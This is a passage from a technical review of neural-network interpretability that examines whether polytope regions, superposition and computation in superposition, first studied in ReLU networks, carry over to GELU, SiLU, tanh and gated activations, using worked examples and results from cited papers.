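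Attention is another obstacle because it multiplies quantities computed from different tokens, so even a transformer with ReLU in every feed-forward layer is not piecewise linear from end to end. Black and colleagues left open how to extend the polytope lens to attention.

The lens also has no good way to separate the features in an input. A passage can be in French and mention a dog, but clustering assigns it to only one cluster. Black and colleagues concede that this amounts to allowing one active feature at a time. They suggest looking for an overcomplete set of directions among the spline codes instead, and say they are unsure whether the benefits of the approach outweigh its drawbacks.

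### From a choice to a weighting

*From Hard to Soft* extends the spline theory to smooth functions by replacing the choice between pieces with a weighted average of them. Balestriero and Baraniuk suppose that each input to a neuron comes from one of several Gaussian clusters, one per affine piece. ReLU applies the piece whose cluster is most probable, while the soft version weights each piece by the probability of its cluster.

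A ReLU neuron with pre-activation x has two pieces, 0 and x. The probability of the "on" piece works out as e^x/(e^x + e^0) = σ(x), so the weighted average is

σ(x)·x + (1 − σ(x))·0 = SiLU(x).

ReLU and SiLU are thus the hard and soft versions of the same two-piece spline. A single parameter β connects them. Let the neuron's weight on the "on" piece be the t between 0 and 1 that maximises

β·t·x + (1 − β)·H(t),

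where H(t) = −t·ln t − (1 − t)·ln(1 − t) is the entropy, which is largest at t = ½. The first term favours the larger piece and the second favours an even mixture. The solution is t = σ(kx) with k = β/(1 − β), where k is the same sharpness as in the tent. At β = ½ the neuron computes SiLU, and as β approaches 1 it approaches ReLU. At β = 0 it computes x/2, which is linear.

Balestriero and Baraniuk note that replacing the entropy with other penalties would produce other activation functions. The penalty term φ(Φ⁻¹(t)) gives GELU, where φ is the normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. If the two terms have equal weight, the maximum is at t = Φ(x), and the neuron computes x·Φ(x).

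The formula for a layer keeps its shape, with fractions between 0 and 1 in the mask where ReLU has only 0s and 1s. "Soft" might suggest regions with slightly fuzzy edges, but at ordinary sharpness there is not much left besides edge. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the share of neurons with a mask entry between 0.05 and 0.95 is:

| Function | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
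| GELU | 90% | 13% |
| SiLU | 99.7% | 23% |

Pre-activations in trained models needn't follow that distribution, and pre-activations of larger magnitude would leave more neurons clearly on or off. Still, describing a GELU layer as a ReLU layer with a few borderline neurons requires evidence about the actual pre-activations, which the theory doesn't supply. Its probabilities come from a model of the inputs that Balestriero and Baraniuk chose because it reproduces known activation functions, and a mask entry of 0.7 doesn't measure the network's confidence in anything.

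### Gated layers

If a gated unit uses ReLU for its gate, the regions remain, but the map inside each is no longer linear. The neuron computes ReLU(g)·u, where g and u are affine functions of the layer's input. It contributes nothing on one side of the surface g = 0 and the quadratic g·u on the other.

With a one-dimensional input, let g = x and u = x − 1. The neuron is on for all positive x and computes x² − x there, so raising x lowers the output when x is below ½ and raises it when x is above ½. Knowing which neurons are on still gives an exact formula, but its terms now involve pairs of inputs, so no single number gives an input's effect.

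Stacking two such layers can produce a polynomial of degree 4, and stacking n layers can produce one of degree 2ⁿ. The boundaries also generally become curved, because a second-layer gate switches where a quadratic function is zero. A bilinear layer has no gate to switch, so one quadratic map covers its whole input space. SwiGLU combines both departures from ReLU by applying a soft mask to a product.

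### Exact maps for one input

Llama-type models have smooth gates, attention and normalisation, and yet Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes linear maps that reproduce their outputs almost to the precision of the computer. The method starts from a fact about ReLU networks without biases: the output equals the network's derivative matrix (its Jacobian) times the input. This fails for a transformer, so Golden changes how the derivative is computed:

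1. Run the model on a prompt and record the values of all its nonlinear terms.
2. In each normalisation step, treat the number that the vector is divided by as a constant.
3. In each attention layer, hold the attention weights fixed, so that the output is a fixed mixture of earlier tokens' vectors.
4. In each gated unit, hold the gate fixed at its recorded value and let only u vary. SiLU(g)·u becomes a constant times u.
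5. Take the derivative of the resulting network. This yields one matrix per input token.

Golden computes a matrix for each input token in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Multiplying each token's input vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Using the ordinary Jacobian instead gives a vector far from the correct one. For an eight-token prompt, the matrices take about 10 seconds to compute on Llama 3.2 3B.

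The matrices are dominated by very few directions. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions correspond to tokens such as "most" and "first", and the leading input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some tokens that have no clear relation to the prompt. Such a map can therefore show which parts of the input contribute to the prediction and along which directions, given the gates and attention weights that the prompt produced.

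A linear map computed with the gates frozen can't explain why the gates took those values, which is half of the computation in a gated network. For example, a SwiGLU neuron with g = 2 and u = 3 has the value 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Golden's method freezes the gate and describes the neuron as 1.76·u, which attributes the whole output to u. Freezing u and the logistic factor instead gives 2.64·g, which is equally exact at this input but attributes the whole output to g. If the gate detects French and u carries the topic, the first map attributes the output to the topic and the second to the language.

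A linear map can therefore reproduce a network's output exactly without explaining how the network produced it. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² sends x exactly to y but reveals nothing about the network. Golden's maps are much more informative because they follow the model's actual weights, but their value depends on whether the right terms were frozen. A steering test offers some support for the maps. Golden took the map for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed its output into the processing of unrelated prompts, and the continuations then mentioned the bridge. These are pilot results, with one example for each of three models.

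The maps also don't extend to other inputs. Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear because the map is very different even a short distance from the input. Golden argues that there is little need to explore the space between prompts, since they consist of discrete tokens. That is reasonable for describing a prediction already made. But researchers usually test an explanation by changing something, such as a word or an activation, and the frozen map doesn't predict the result of the change. The map of a ReLU region does, as long as the change stays inside the region.

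### Regions that don't depend on the activation function

Every language model has one set of exact regions. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score that is an affine function of the final vector, and the highest score wins. The final vectors for which a given token wins form a convex polytope, by the same reasoning as for a max-affine spline. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, define a concept as one of these polytopes and a category such as "pet" as a union of several. This holds for ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU models because no activation function comes between the final vector and the scores.

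Ma and Wolfinger also extend the analysis of regions to the transformer's layers by decomposing those layers into piecewise-linear operators. If the model has smooth neurons, this requires a piecewise-linear approximation, so the regions belong to the approximation rather than to the original model.

Regions can also come from the data. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 Gaussian clusters to the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which both have gated units. Each cluster has a centre and ten directions of variation around it, so an activation is described by a region plus an offset within it. Some clusters were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. In most settings, moving activations towards a cluster's centre steered the models better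 than sparse-autoencoder features did.

This recovers much of what Black and colleagues hoped for, including locally valid directions, without using the neurons' switching points. It also suggests that activation space can have local structure without ReLU's corners. We don't know whether ReLU models would have the same clusters, because the study compared only two models, which differ in many other ways.

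### Which claims need true regions

Counting linear regions requires a piecewise-linear network. A GELU network has no such regions, and approximating it with straight pieces doesn't help, because the count then depends on the chosen accuracy. If the pieces connect evenly spaced points on GELU's curve between −4 and 4, an error of 0.01 requires about 25 pieces and an error of 0.001 requires about 80. A theorem that measures a ReLU network's complexity by its number of regions therefore has no direct counterpart for GELU. Researchers can still compare sign patterns, but this measures how often pre-activations change sign rather than how often the computation changes.

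Exact attribution within a region also depends on ReLU. If a ReLU neuron is on and has no bias, its value equals its slope times its pre-activation, so the frozen mask and the gradient give the same answer. For GELU at a pre-activation of 1, the value is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, so multiplying the gradient by the input overstates the neuron's contribution by 29%. The frozen mask gives the right value but the wrong response to a small change in the input. Anyone interpreting a smooth network therefore has to choose whether to explain a neuron's value or its response to small changes.

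For small changes, a linear description of a smooth network is still a good approximation. If a GELU neuron's pre-activation moves by δ, the tangent line is wrong by at most 0.4δ², or 0.004 for a move of 0.1. ReLU has no error until the pre-activation crosses zero, after which the error grows in proportion to the distance past zero. Sharpening GELU by a factor of k to bring it closer to ReLU multiplies its worst-case tangent error by k.

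Only some formal guarantees for ReLU networks carry over to smooth activations. Some methods prove a property by checking every region, where the problem reduces to linear inequalities. These don't carry over, because they need finitely many regions with an exact linear map on each. Other proofs need only bounds on each neuron, which smooth functions also have. For example, GELU(x) always lies between ReLU(x) − 0.17 and ReLU(x), so a proof that allows for that gap at every neuron is valid for the GELU network. But the gaps add up, and in a layer of 3,072 neurons the guarantee may be too loose to be useful unless the bounds are much tighter.

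## Does superposition still appear in toy models when ReLU is replaced?

Superposition still appears in toy models with most other activation functions, but its amount and geometry change. In the standard toy model, GELU and SiLU give milder superposition than ReLU, and tanh gives almost none. Part of the difference comes from how the toy model scores its outputs rather than from the function's shape.

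### The ReLU model

Elhage and colleagues built a network that squeezes n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

1. Draw an input x. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely.
2. Compress it to h = Wx. Column W_i of the matrix is the direction of feature i.
3. Reconstruct it as x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).
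4. Train W and b to minimise the sum of I_i(x_i − x'_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

An important difference between the toy model and a transformer's feed-forward layer is that the toy model's activation function comes last, with no weights after it, while each neuron in the feed-forward layer is followed by a write vector.

Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two feature directions, and the off-diagonal entries measure interference. Negative interference causes no error when a single feature is active. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. One feature of strength t produces the pre-activations (t, −t/2, −t/2), and ReLU returns (t, 0, 0). But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is the same as when no feature is active.

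Removing positive interference requires a negative bias. Five directions arranged as a regular pentagon have a dot product of 0.31 with each neighbour. Scaling WᵀW by 1.45 and setting every bias to −0.45 gives an output of 1 for a feature at full strength and 0 for its neighbours. But a feature at half strength then comes out as 0.28 instead of 0.5, so the bias also suppresses weak signals. Elhage and colleagues found only a slight negative bias in the trained pentagons.

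### Phase changes and polygons

Without an activation function, the model always keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU model does the same when features are dense. As they become sparser, it stores extra features, at first in antipodal pairs, where two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions.

The case of two equally important features in one dimension shows why. Let p = 1 − S be the density, the probability that a feature is active. Keeping one feature and setting the other to its average gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal code W = (1, −1) makes errors only when both features are active, and its loss is p²/3. Superposition therefore has the lower loss when p is below 4/7. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to about 0.16.

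The best code switches abruptly at such a threshold, and Elhage and colleagues call this switch a phase change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for the case without biases. It showed that some transitions were smooth, and that when both features were dense and important, the best solution could point them in the same direction.

With 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, the trained model arranged features into recognisable shapes, including antipodal pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms. Each feature uses half a dimension in an antipodal pair, two thirds in a triangle and two fifths in a pentagon. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) classifies all these shapes by the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The classification is based on the weights, so it can be applied to a model with any activation function,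 but it doesn't predict which shapes another function would produce.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly peculiar to their model, and called them "too elegant to be true". They considered the geometry and learning dynamics much less certain to generalise than some of their other findings. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research carried out an early replication and reported, in another comment that Elhage and colleagues published, that the phase diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function".

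### Two features in one dimension

With the antipodal code W = (1, −1), the input (1, 0) gives pre-activations (1, −1), and the correct output is (1, 0).

| Function | Output | Squared error | Average error, same weights | Average error, best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | (0.84, −0.16) | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| SiLU | (0.73, −0.27) | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| tanh | (0.76, −0.76) | 0.64 | 0.248 | 0.167 |
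| None | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The last two columns average over inputs with exactly one active feature, which can have any strength between 0 and 1. In the final column, WᵀW is multiplied by the factor that gives the smallest error, with the bias at zero. This factor is about 1.2 for GELU, 1.3 for SiLU and 0.5 for tanh.

A code that stores one feature perfectly and drops the other has an average error of 1/6, or 0.167. GELU's antipodal code has about an eighth of that error and SiLU's a bit more than a quarter, so superposition is still worthwhile with both functions. With tanh, it offers no improvement over storing one feature.

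Rescaling cannot remove tanh's error on an antipodal pair, because tanh is an odd function, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If the output for the active feature is y, the output for the inactive one is −y. If the active feature's true value is t, the squared error is (t − y)² + y², which is at least t²/2. This minimum averages 1/6 over t. The same limit applies to an antipodal pair with any odd activation function and no bias.

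Adding a small bias barely helps the smooth functions, because it makes the output wrong on the empty input, which is the most common input when features are sparse. A large negative bias works well if features are all-or-nothing. With WᵀW scaled by 4.14 and a bias of −3, GELU gives 1.00 for an active feature, almost exactly 0 for the inactive feature paired with it, and −0.004 for both features on an empty input. But a feature at half strength comes out as −0.16 instead of 0.5, while ReLU gets every strength right without a bias.

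This comparison probably exaggerates the practical difference between ReLU and GELU. Rescaling can bring GELU close to ReLU, but only with a weight after the activation function, which the toy model lacks.

### Training with other functions

In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) trained the model with six activation functions. They compressed ten features into five dimensions and two features into one, varying the features' sparsity and importance. They also compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions.

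| Function | What they found |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Antipodal pairs; almost complete superposition at sparsities above 0.9 |
| GELU, SiLU | Many antipodal pairs, but usually with one dominant feature; many features kept separate even at high sparsity |
| Sigmoid (the logistic function) | Superposition of all features as soon as there was any sparsity |
| tanh | Almost the same as no activation function |
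| SoLU | Superposition at every sparsity |

SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight, so each output depends on all the pre-activations. Its designers meant it to make language models, rather than toy models, more interpretable.

The contrast between sigmoid and tanh is the most informative result, because the two curves are identical apart from shifting and scaling: σ(z) = ½ + ½tanh(z/2). Sigmoid can give an inactive feature an output near 0 if its pre-activation is very negative. For example, with WᵀW scaled by 10 and a bias of −5, it turns the input (1, 0) into (0.993, 0.000). With tanh, a very negative pre-activation gives an output near −1, but the target is 0. Lad and Kostolansky also attribute the difference to the targets, which lie between 0 and 1 and so leave the negative half of tanh's range useless. The next layer of a larger network could shift and rescale tanh's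 outputs, so this result is weak evidence against superposition in tanh networks generally.

The result for GELU and SiLU is harder to explain, because the two-feature calculation suggests that superposition should give a lower loss than keeping features separate. With GELU, when the features are very sparse and the second is a tenth as important as the first, the antipodal code has an expected loss of about 0.024p, compared with 0.036p for storing only the first feature.

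Training may simply fail to reach the better one. Start from a network that represents only the first feature, and give the second a small weight:

- With ReLU, a small weight of the opposite sign causes no interference on single-feature inputs, so the loss falls immediately.
- With GELU, whose slope at zero is ½, a small weight of either sign causes interference. The interference and the benefit both grow with the square of the weight. If the second feature is less than about 0.4 times as important as the first, the interference is larger and the weight shrinks back to zero.

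A smooth function can thus leave training stuck at a solution without superposition, even when one with superposition would have a lower loss. Lad and Kostolansky didn't test this, and suggest instead that GELU and SiLU may be better at picking up sparse signals. They conclude that the two functions could make larger models more interpretable, but their toy model is weak evidence for this because it has no weights after its activation function.

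Two of their measurements also need care. The number of features sharing one hidden coordinate means little when there is more than one hidden dimension, because the hidden layer is linear and so has no privileged basis. The measured number of features per dimension was nearly 20 for sigmoid and SoLU in the experiment with 200 features and 20 dimensions, where the maximum possible is 10. This is probably because the measure, as Elhage and colleagues defined it, divides the number of hidden dimensions by the sum of the squared weights. That counts features correctly only if every stored feature has a direction of length 1, and sigmoid needs much longer ones.

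The same problem affects another result. With ReLU, the number of dimensions per feature tends to stay at 1 or ½ as sparsity changes, and Lad and Kostolansky did not see this with any other function. A GELU model made entirely of antipodal pairs would measure about 0.42 instead of 0.5, because its best weights are larger. The value could still have stayed at 0.42 as sparsity changed, but they report no such plateau.

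A later informal survey reran the model with 26 functions besides ReLU. Its results matched the earlier findings that tanh gives very little superposition and that GELU behaves like a smoother ReLU, with less superposition as sparsity rises. Yet it also listed GELU among the functions with the most superposition. Sigmoid produced a lot of superposition in one set of runs but only a limited amount in another, which used different training code. SoLU produced more than softmax in one set and, at high sparsity, less than ReLU in the other. The survey did not explain these conflicts, but noted that a bug was possible.

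The survey did find that models with different activation functions often reached similar losses despite having very different amounts of superposition, which fits the calculation above. The activation function may therefore affect which of several nearly equal solutions training finds. But both this survey and Lad and Kostolansky's study are small, and neither is strong evidence about an individual function.

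### Squares, cubes and large models

Mathematical results more firmly support the claim that superposition doesn't depend on ReLU. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) analysed a one-layer model with a quadratic activation function. Its task involves computing with features as well as storing them, so the comparison with the ReLU model is not exact. Their phase diagram differed from the ReLU model's in its details but shared three qualitative properties with it.

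In the quadratic model, the benefit of sharing dimensions depends on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average second power. Shi and colleagues explain that features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is active with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible once p is below 0.6. Sparsity therefore encourages superposition here too, but the quadratic model favours one large group of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small polygons.

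Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds for odd powers such as t³. They keep the tied weights of the original model, remove the bias and let features be positive or negative with equal probability. Their measure is how far the best weights can reduce the loss compared with always outputting zero:

| Model | Largest possible reduction in loss |
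|---|---|
| No activation function | of order pd |
| Power m, no superposition | of order pd |
| Power m, superposition allowed, very sparse features | of order pd^m |

Here d is the number of hidden dimensions and m is the power. The result in the last row requires more than d^m features and a density p of at most about d^(−m). Under these conditions, superposition with t³ improves the reduction by a factor of order d².

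The function t³ is negative for negative inputs and zero only at zero, so it has neither of ReLU's special properties. It is also odd, which rules out any gain from antipodal pairs. It still allows superposition because the features overlap only slightly. In d dimensions, d^m directions can have overlaps no larger than a constant divided by √d, and cubing makes small overlaps much smaller. An overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while a signal of 1 remains 1. Tanh does the reverse around zero, compressing large values more than small ones.

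This proves that good superposed codes exist, but Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner build theirs with tools from finite-field theory and doubt that gradient descent would find anything so structured. In numerical tests with 10 and 15 dimensions and 6,000 features, however, optimised weights did follow the predicted trend when features were very sparse.

Large ReLU models also look less like the polygons. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) solved a version of the toy model with separate compression and reconstruction weights, in the limit of many interchangeable features. In a trained example with 512 features and a density of 4.5%, the diagonal entries of the combined weight matrix were all close to 1.29, the biases were all close to −0.18, and the off-diagonal entries looked like noise. The interference from other features adds up to roughly Gaussian noise at each output,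 and the details of individual weights no longer matter.

Noise of this kind is positive half the time, so suppressing negative values is not enough. Suppose the noise in a silent feature's pre-activation has a small variance σ². The expected squared error in its output is:

| Function | Bias | Error on a silent feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | σ² |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.5σ² |
| GELU | 0 | about 0.25σ² |
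| ReLU | −2σ | 0.006σ² |

With no bias, GELU does better than ReLU because it halves small values of either sign. ReLU's advantage is that a small negative bias can move its threshold just above the noise. GELU has no comparably sharp threshold unless its input is scaled up, and here, too, no later weight can scale the output back down.

Cowsik and colleagues also conclude that, for sparse features, replacing ReLU with any other function applied separately to each output can improve the loss by at most a constant factor. Each output receives only the sum of its own feature and the noise, so no such function can separate the two completely. This result does not limit how much worse than ReLU another function could be.

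### Do silent features need exact zeros?

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a success criterion that seems to require exact zeros. Features are either 0 or 1, and the model succeeds if ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is nonzero for exactly the active features. The sizes of the nonzero outputs don't matter.

For well-spread directions, the model succeeds with high probability on random inputs with up to roughly d/log n active features, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of features. Guaranteeing success on every possible input limits the number of active features to order √d, which is far fewer. For example, if every pair among 50 directions in 25 dimensions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7, the guarantee holds for any three active features, but with four, the worst-case interference is as large as the signal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues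 show an example where recovery works with six active features, so the guarantee is much stricter than necessary for typical inputs.

GELU fails this test if any nonzero output counts as "active", because its output is zero only when the pre-activation is zero. But the theorems rely on a bias that makes the pre-activation positive for active features and zero or negative for silent ones. GELU, SiLU and tanh are positive exactly when their input is positive, just as ReLU is. If only a positive output counts as "active", the same weights and biases pass the test with all four functions, and even with no activation function.

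Superposition therefore does not require the exact zeros that ReLU produces. These zeros do make a model easier to interpret, because a researcher needs no cut-off to decide which outputs to ignore. They also keep negative interference from adding to the loss, which is probably why ReLU models form such clean antipodal pairs and polygons.

### What the loss counts as an error

A linear model can identify which features are active, but it never learns superposition in the original experiments because the loss penalizes every wrong output, including small values on inactive features. Most features are inactive on any input, so those errors dominate the loss.

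An informal experiment changed only this part of the setup and the inputs needed to test it. It used 100 features, two dimensions and no activation function. Each input had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature was present with probability 0.95 and had a value of at most 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target.

The trained model gave each of the 100 features a direction in the plane. When features were switched on one at a time, the largest output was the correct one for 31 of them. When the model was trained on inputs that contained only the target, the largest output was correct for more than 50.

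The new loss ignores large errors in the outputs of inactive features. Suppose the 100 directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle. If one feature is active with strength t, its own output is exactly t, so the new loss is zero. The other outputs should be zero, but their squares add up to 49t², or about 16 on average. Under the original loss, this code would be far worse than outputting all zeros, which gives an average loss of only 1/3.

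Critics objected that the experiment makes the task unrealistically easy, because a real network has to read features back without mistaking inactive ones for active ones. The experimenters accepted that the setting was different, but argued that real models might have an effective way to handle heavy interference. They also pointed out that choosing which output to score acts as a hidden nonlinearity.

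The original loss is the better guide to most of a language model, because a later layer that reads a feature's strength will also pick up any interference on it, even when the feature is inactive. The other loss more closely resembles the model's output, where the lower scores can be wrong in many ways without changing which token scores highest and is therefore the most likely to come next.

The loss also affects how well a linear probe appears to work. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for an antipodal pair of all-or-nothing features, the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. A ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is the feature density, or about 95% when p is 5%. A mediocre linear probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

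The loss should be considered first of the three candidate explanations, because it determines whether interference on inactive features has to be removed. If it does have to be removed, an activation function can help by suppressing negative values, as ReLU does, or by shrinking small values relative to large ones, as t³ does. GELU and SiLU do some of both without producing exact zeros. This is enough to make superposition worthwhile in the two-feature model, though with a higher loss than ReLU gives.

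## Can a network compute with superposed features without ReLU?

A network can compute with superposed features using GELU, SiLU or gated units. The basic operations only need some nonlinearity, and ReLU mainly makes the results exact. The evidence is mostly mathematical, since the trained examples researchers have analyzed so far use ReLU.

A network computes with superposed features when it uses them to produce new features, such as "is written in French and mentions a dog", rather than only storing them for later layers to read. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features.

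### One AND

Let a and b be features that are each either 0 or 1. Their logical AND is 1 only if both are 1. No linear function can compute it, because any linear function that gives 0 for (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) also gives 0 for (1,1). A single ReLU neuron computes it exactly as ReLU(a + b − 1).

If a and b are stored in superposition, the neuron's readings of them also contain interference. The last three columns show what happens when both readings are too high by 0.1.

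| Neuron | None active | One active | Both active | None, with interference | One, with interference | Both, with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| GELU(a + b − 1) | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.17 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| The same, sharpened with k = 3 | −0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | −0.007 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Bilinear, a·b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
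| SwiGLU, 1.37·SiLU(a)·b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 or 0.11 | 1.24 |

Gated units compute with superposed features at least as well as ReLU does. ReLU's advantage is that it removes interference completely when neither feature is active, which is by far the most common case if features are sparse.

GELU's errors on clean inputs are also easy to correct. Adding 0.16, subtracting 0.16·(a + b) and dividing by 0.68 gives exactly 0, 0 and 1. The correction is linear, and the residual stream already carries a and b, so a later layer can apply it. The same method works for any activation function f where f(1) − 2f(0) + f(−1) is not zero. This quantity is 1 for ReLU, 0.68 for GELU and 0.46 for SiLU. It is 0 for tanh, which therefore needs a different bias.

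### Many ANDs on shared neurons

A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so giving every AND its own neuron is expensive. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a layer that computes all of them with shared neurons:

1. Connect each neuron to a small random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1 and apply ReLU. The activation value is then the number of active features in the subset minus one, or zero if there are none. This step uses ReLU.
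3. To read the AND of a and b, average the neurons whose subsets contain both.
4. Bound the error by counting how many of those neurons other active features could switch on. This step also relies on ReLU, because it treats every other neuron as exactly zero.

For a fixed number of active features, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features, and as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number grows roughly as √m/ε². These bounds describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log m raised to the power in the first bound is already about 25 billion.

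Replacing ReLU with GELU in step 2 produces an error that averaging can't remove. Suppose that each neuron reads 5% of the features and that three features are active. The average readings are:

| | Neither feature of the pair active | One active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| GELU | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

With 1,000 features, 496,506 of the 499,500 pairs have neither feature active. A later neuron that adds up the readings from 50 such pairs gets about −6.5 with GELU, compared with 0.4 with ReLU. Using more neurons per pair would reduce the random scatter in each reading but not this offset, because nearly all the neurons' errors have the same sign.

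Sharpening GELU solves the problem because, with clean inputs, the pre-activations in this construction are whole numbers. They never fall just beside ReLU's corner at zero, where GELU approximates ReLU worst. At k = 3, a neuron with no active inputs contributes −0.001, and the construction works almost as well as with ReLU.

### Random weights

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a ReLU layer with random weights and no bias makes all pairwise ANDs readable. The AND of features a and b can be read by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the others. They took the idea from quadratic activation functions and write that the strategy works for an "arbitrary (reasonable, and in particular nonlinear) activation function", but their proof covers only ReLU.

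With a quadratic activation, a neuron that reads a with weight s and b with weight t, each either 1 or −1, produces the term 2st·ab when it squares its pre-activation. Multiplying each neuron's output by its own st turns this term into 2ab. When the outputs are summed over neurons, the 2ab terms add up, while the terms from other pairs keep random signs and mostly cancel. A bilinear neuron computes the same square if its two read vectors are equal.

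ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term contributes only noise, and the |x|/2 term serves the same purpose as the square. GELU and SiLU also have a part that is the same for x and −x, but tanh does not. With random weights and no bias, tanh therefore gives an average reading of zero for every AND. This makes "arbitrary" too broad unless "reasonable" excludes odd functions such as tanh.

With weights of 1 and −1 and three active features, the sums are simple enough to compare the functions directly. The readout in this table is scaled so that a true AND gives 1 on average.

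| Function | Neurons needed for a typical error of 0.05 | Average reading of a true AND if no third feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 2,100 | 1.00 |
| SiLU | 6,300 | 1.35 |
| GELU | 6,700 | 1.65 |
| ReLU | 9,600 | 2.00 |

ReLU comes last on both counts. The final column also shows why Hänni and colleagues have to assume in their proof that all input vectors have about the same length, which they enforce with an extra ReLU network. This assumption is unnecessary with the square, because its reading of a true AND doesn't depend on how many other features are active.

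The result about random weights is a warning for interpretability, because it means a linear probe can find an AND that the network didn't learn in training and that no later layer uses. The effect doesn't depend on ReLU, so the warning applies equally to GELU and gated models.

### Many layers

If one layer's outputs feed the next, small errors can grow. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with error-correcting layers, which round each neuron's value to the nearest whole number. Between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

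3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3).

The function is exactly 0 below 1/3 and exactly 1 above 2/3, so it corrects a value of 0.1 to 0. With this correction, a network of width d can imitate deep Boolean circuits of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This step depends most on ReLU's shape, but an approximate version is enough. With GELU sharpened by k = 10, the same formula turns 0.1 into −0.007, shrinking the error by a factor of about 15. Two bilinear layers can compute 3x² − 2x³, which is flat at 0 and 1 and turns 0.1 into 0.028, but this polynomial amplifies large errors.

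There is some evidence of error correction in models without ReLU. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output. They call this weak evidence. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), later experiments on large language models found signs of error correction for specific features.

### How many neurons does it take?

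In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove lower and upper bounds for a slightly different task, in which the network has to compute a chosen list of m′ ANDs with both its inputs and outputs in superposition.

The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose one architecture can compute any such list, given the right parameters. Different lists require different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to tell all possible lists apart. There are about 2^189,000 ordered lists of 10,000 ANDs on 1,000 features, so the parameters need about 189,000 bits. In general, the number of bits grows at least as fast as m′ log m′. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make mistakes on a constant fraction (less than half) of the relevant inputs.

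This part holds for any activation function, because it treats the network as an arbitrary function of its parameters and input. Converting bits to neurons also requires assuming square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. The number of neurons must then grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). With 8-bit parameters in a single square matrix, the example needs at least 154 neurons. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of the usual two, which changes the constant but not the growth rate.

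Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, only about log m′. The number of features a layer can store is therefore exponential in its width, while the number it can compute in this sense is at most about the square of its width.

Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle every list of ANDs, not to any single function. Hänni and colleagues' construction therefore doesn't violate the bound, even though it computes roughly m²/2 ANDs with about √m neurons. It always computes the same list, all the pairs, so its parameters don't have to specify a choice.

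The upper bound is a ReLU construction with about √m′·log m′ neurons, close to the minimum. For features that appear in few ANDs, it works as follows:

1. Estimate each input feature from the superposed vector. This is linear.
2. Assign a random set of neurons to every AND, and route both of its inputs there. With a bias of −1, the pre-activations are 1, 0 or −1, and ReLU keeps only the 1.
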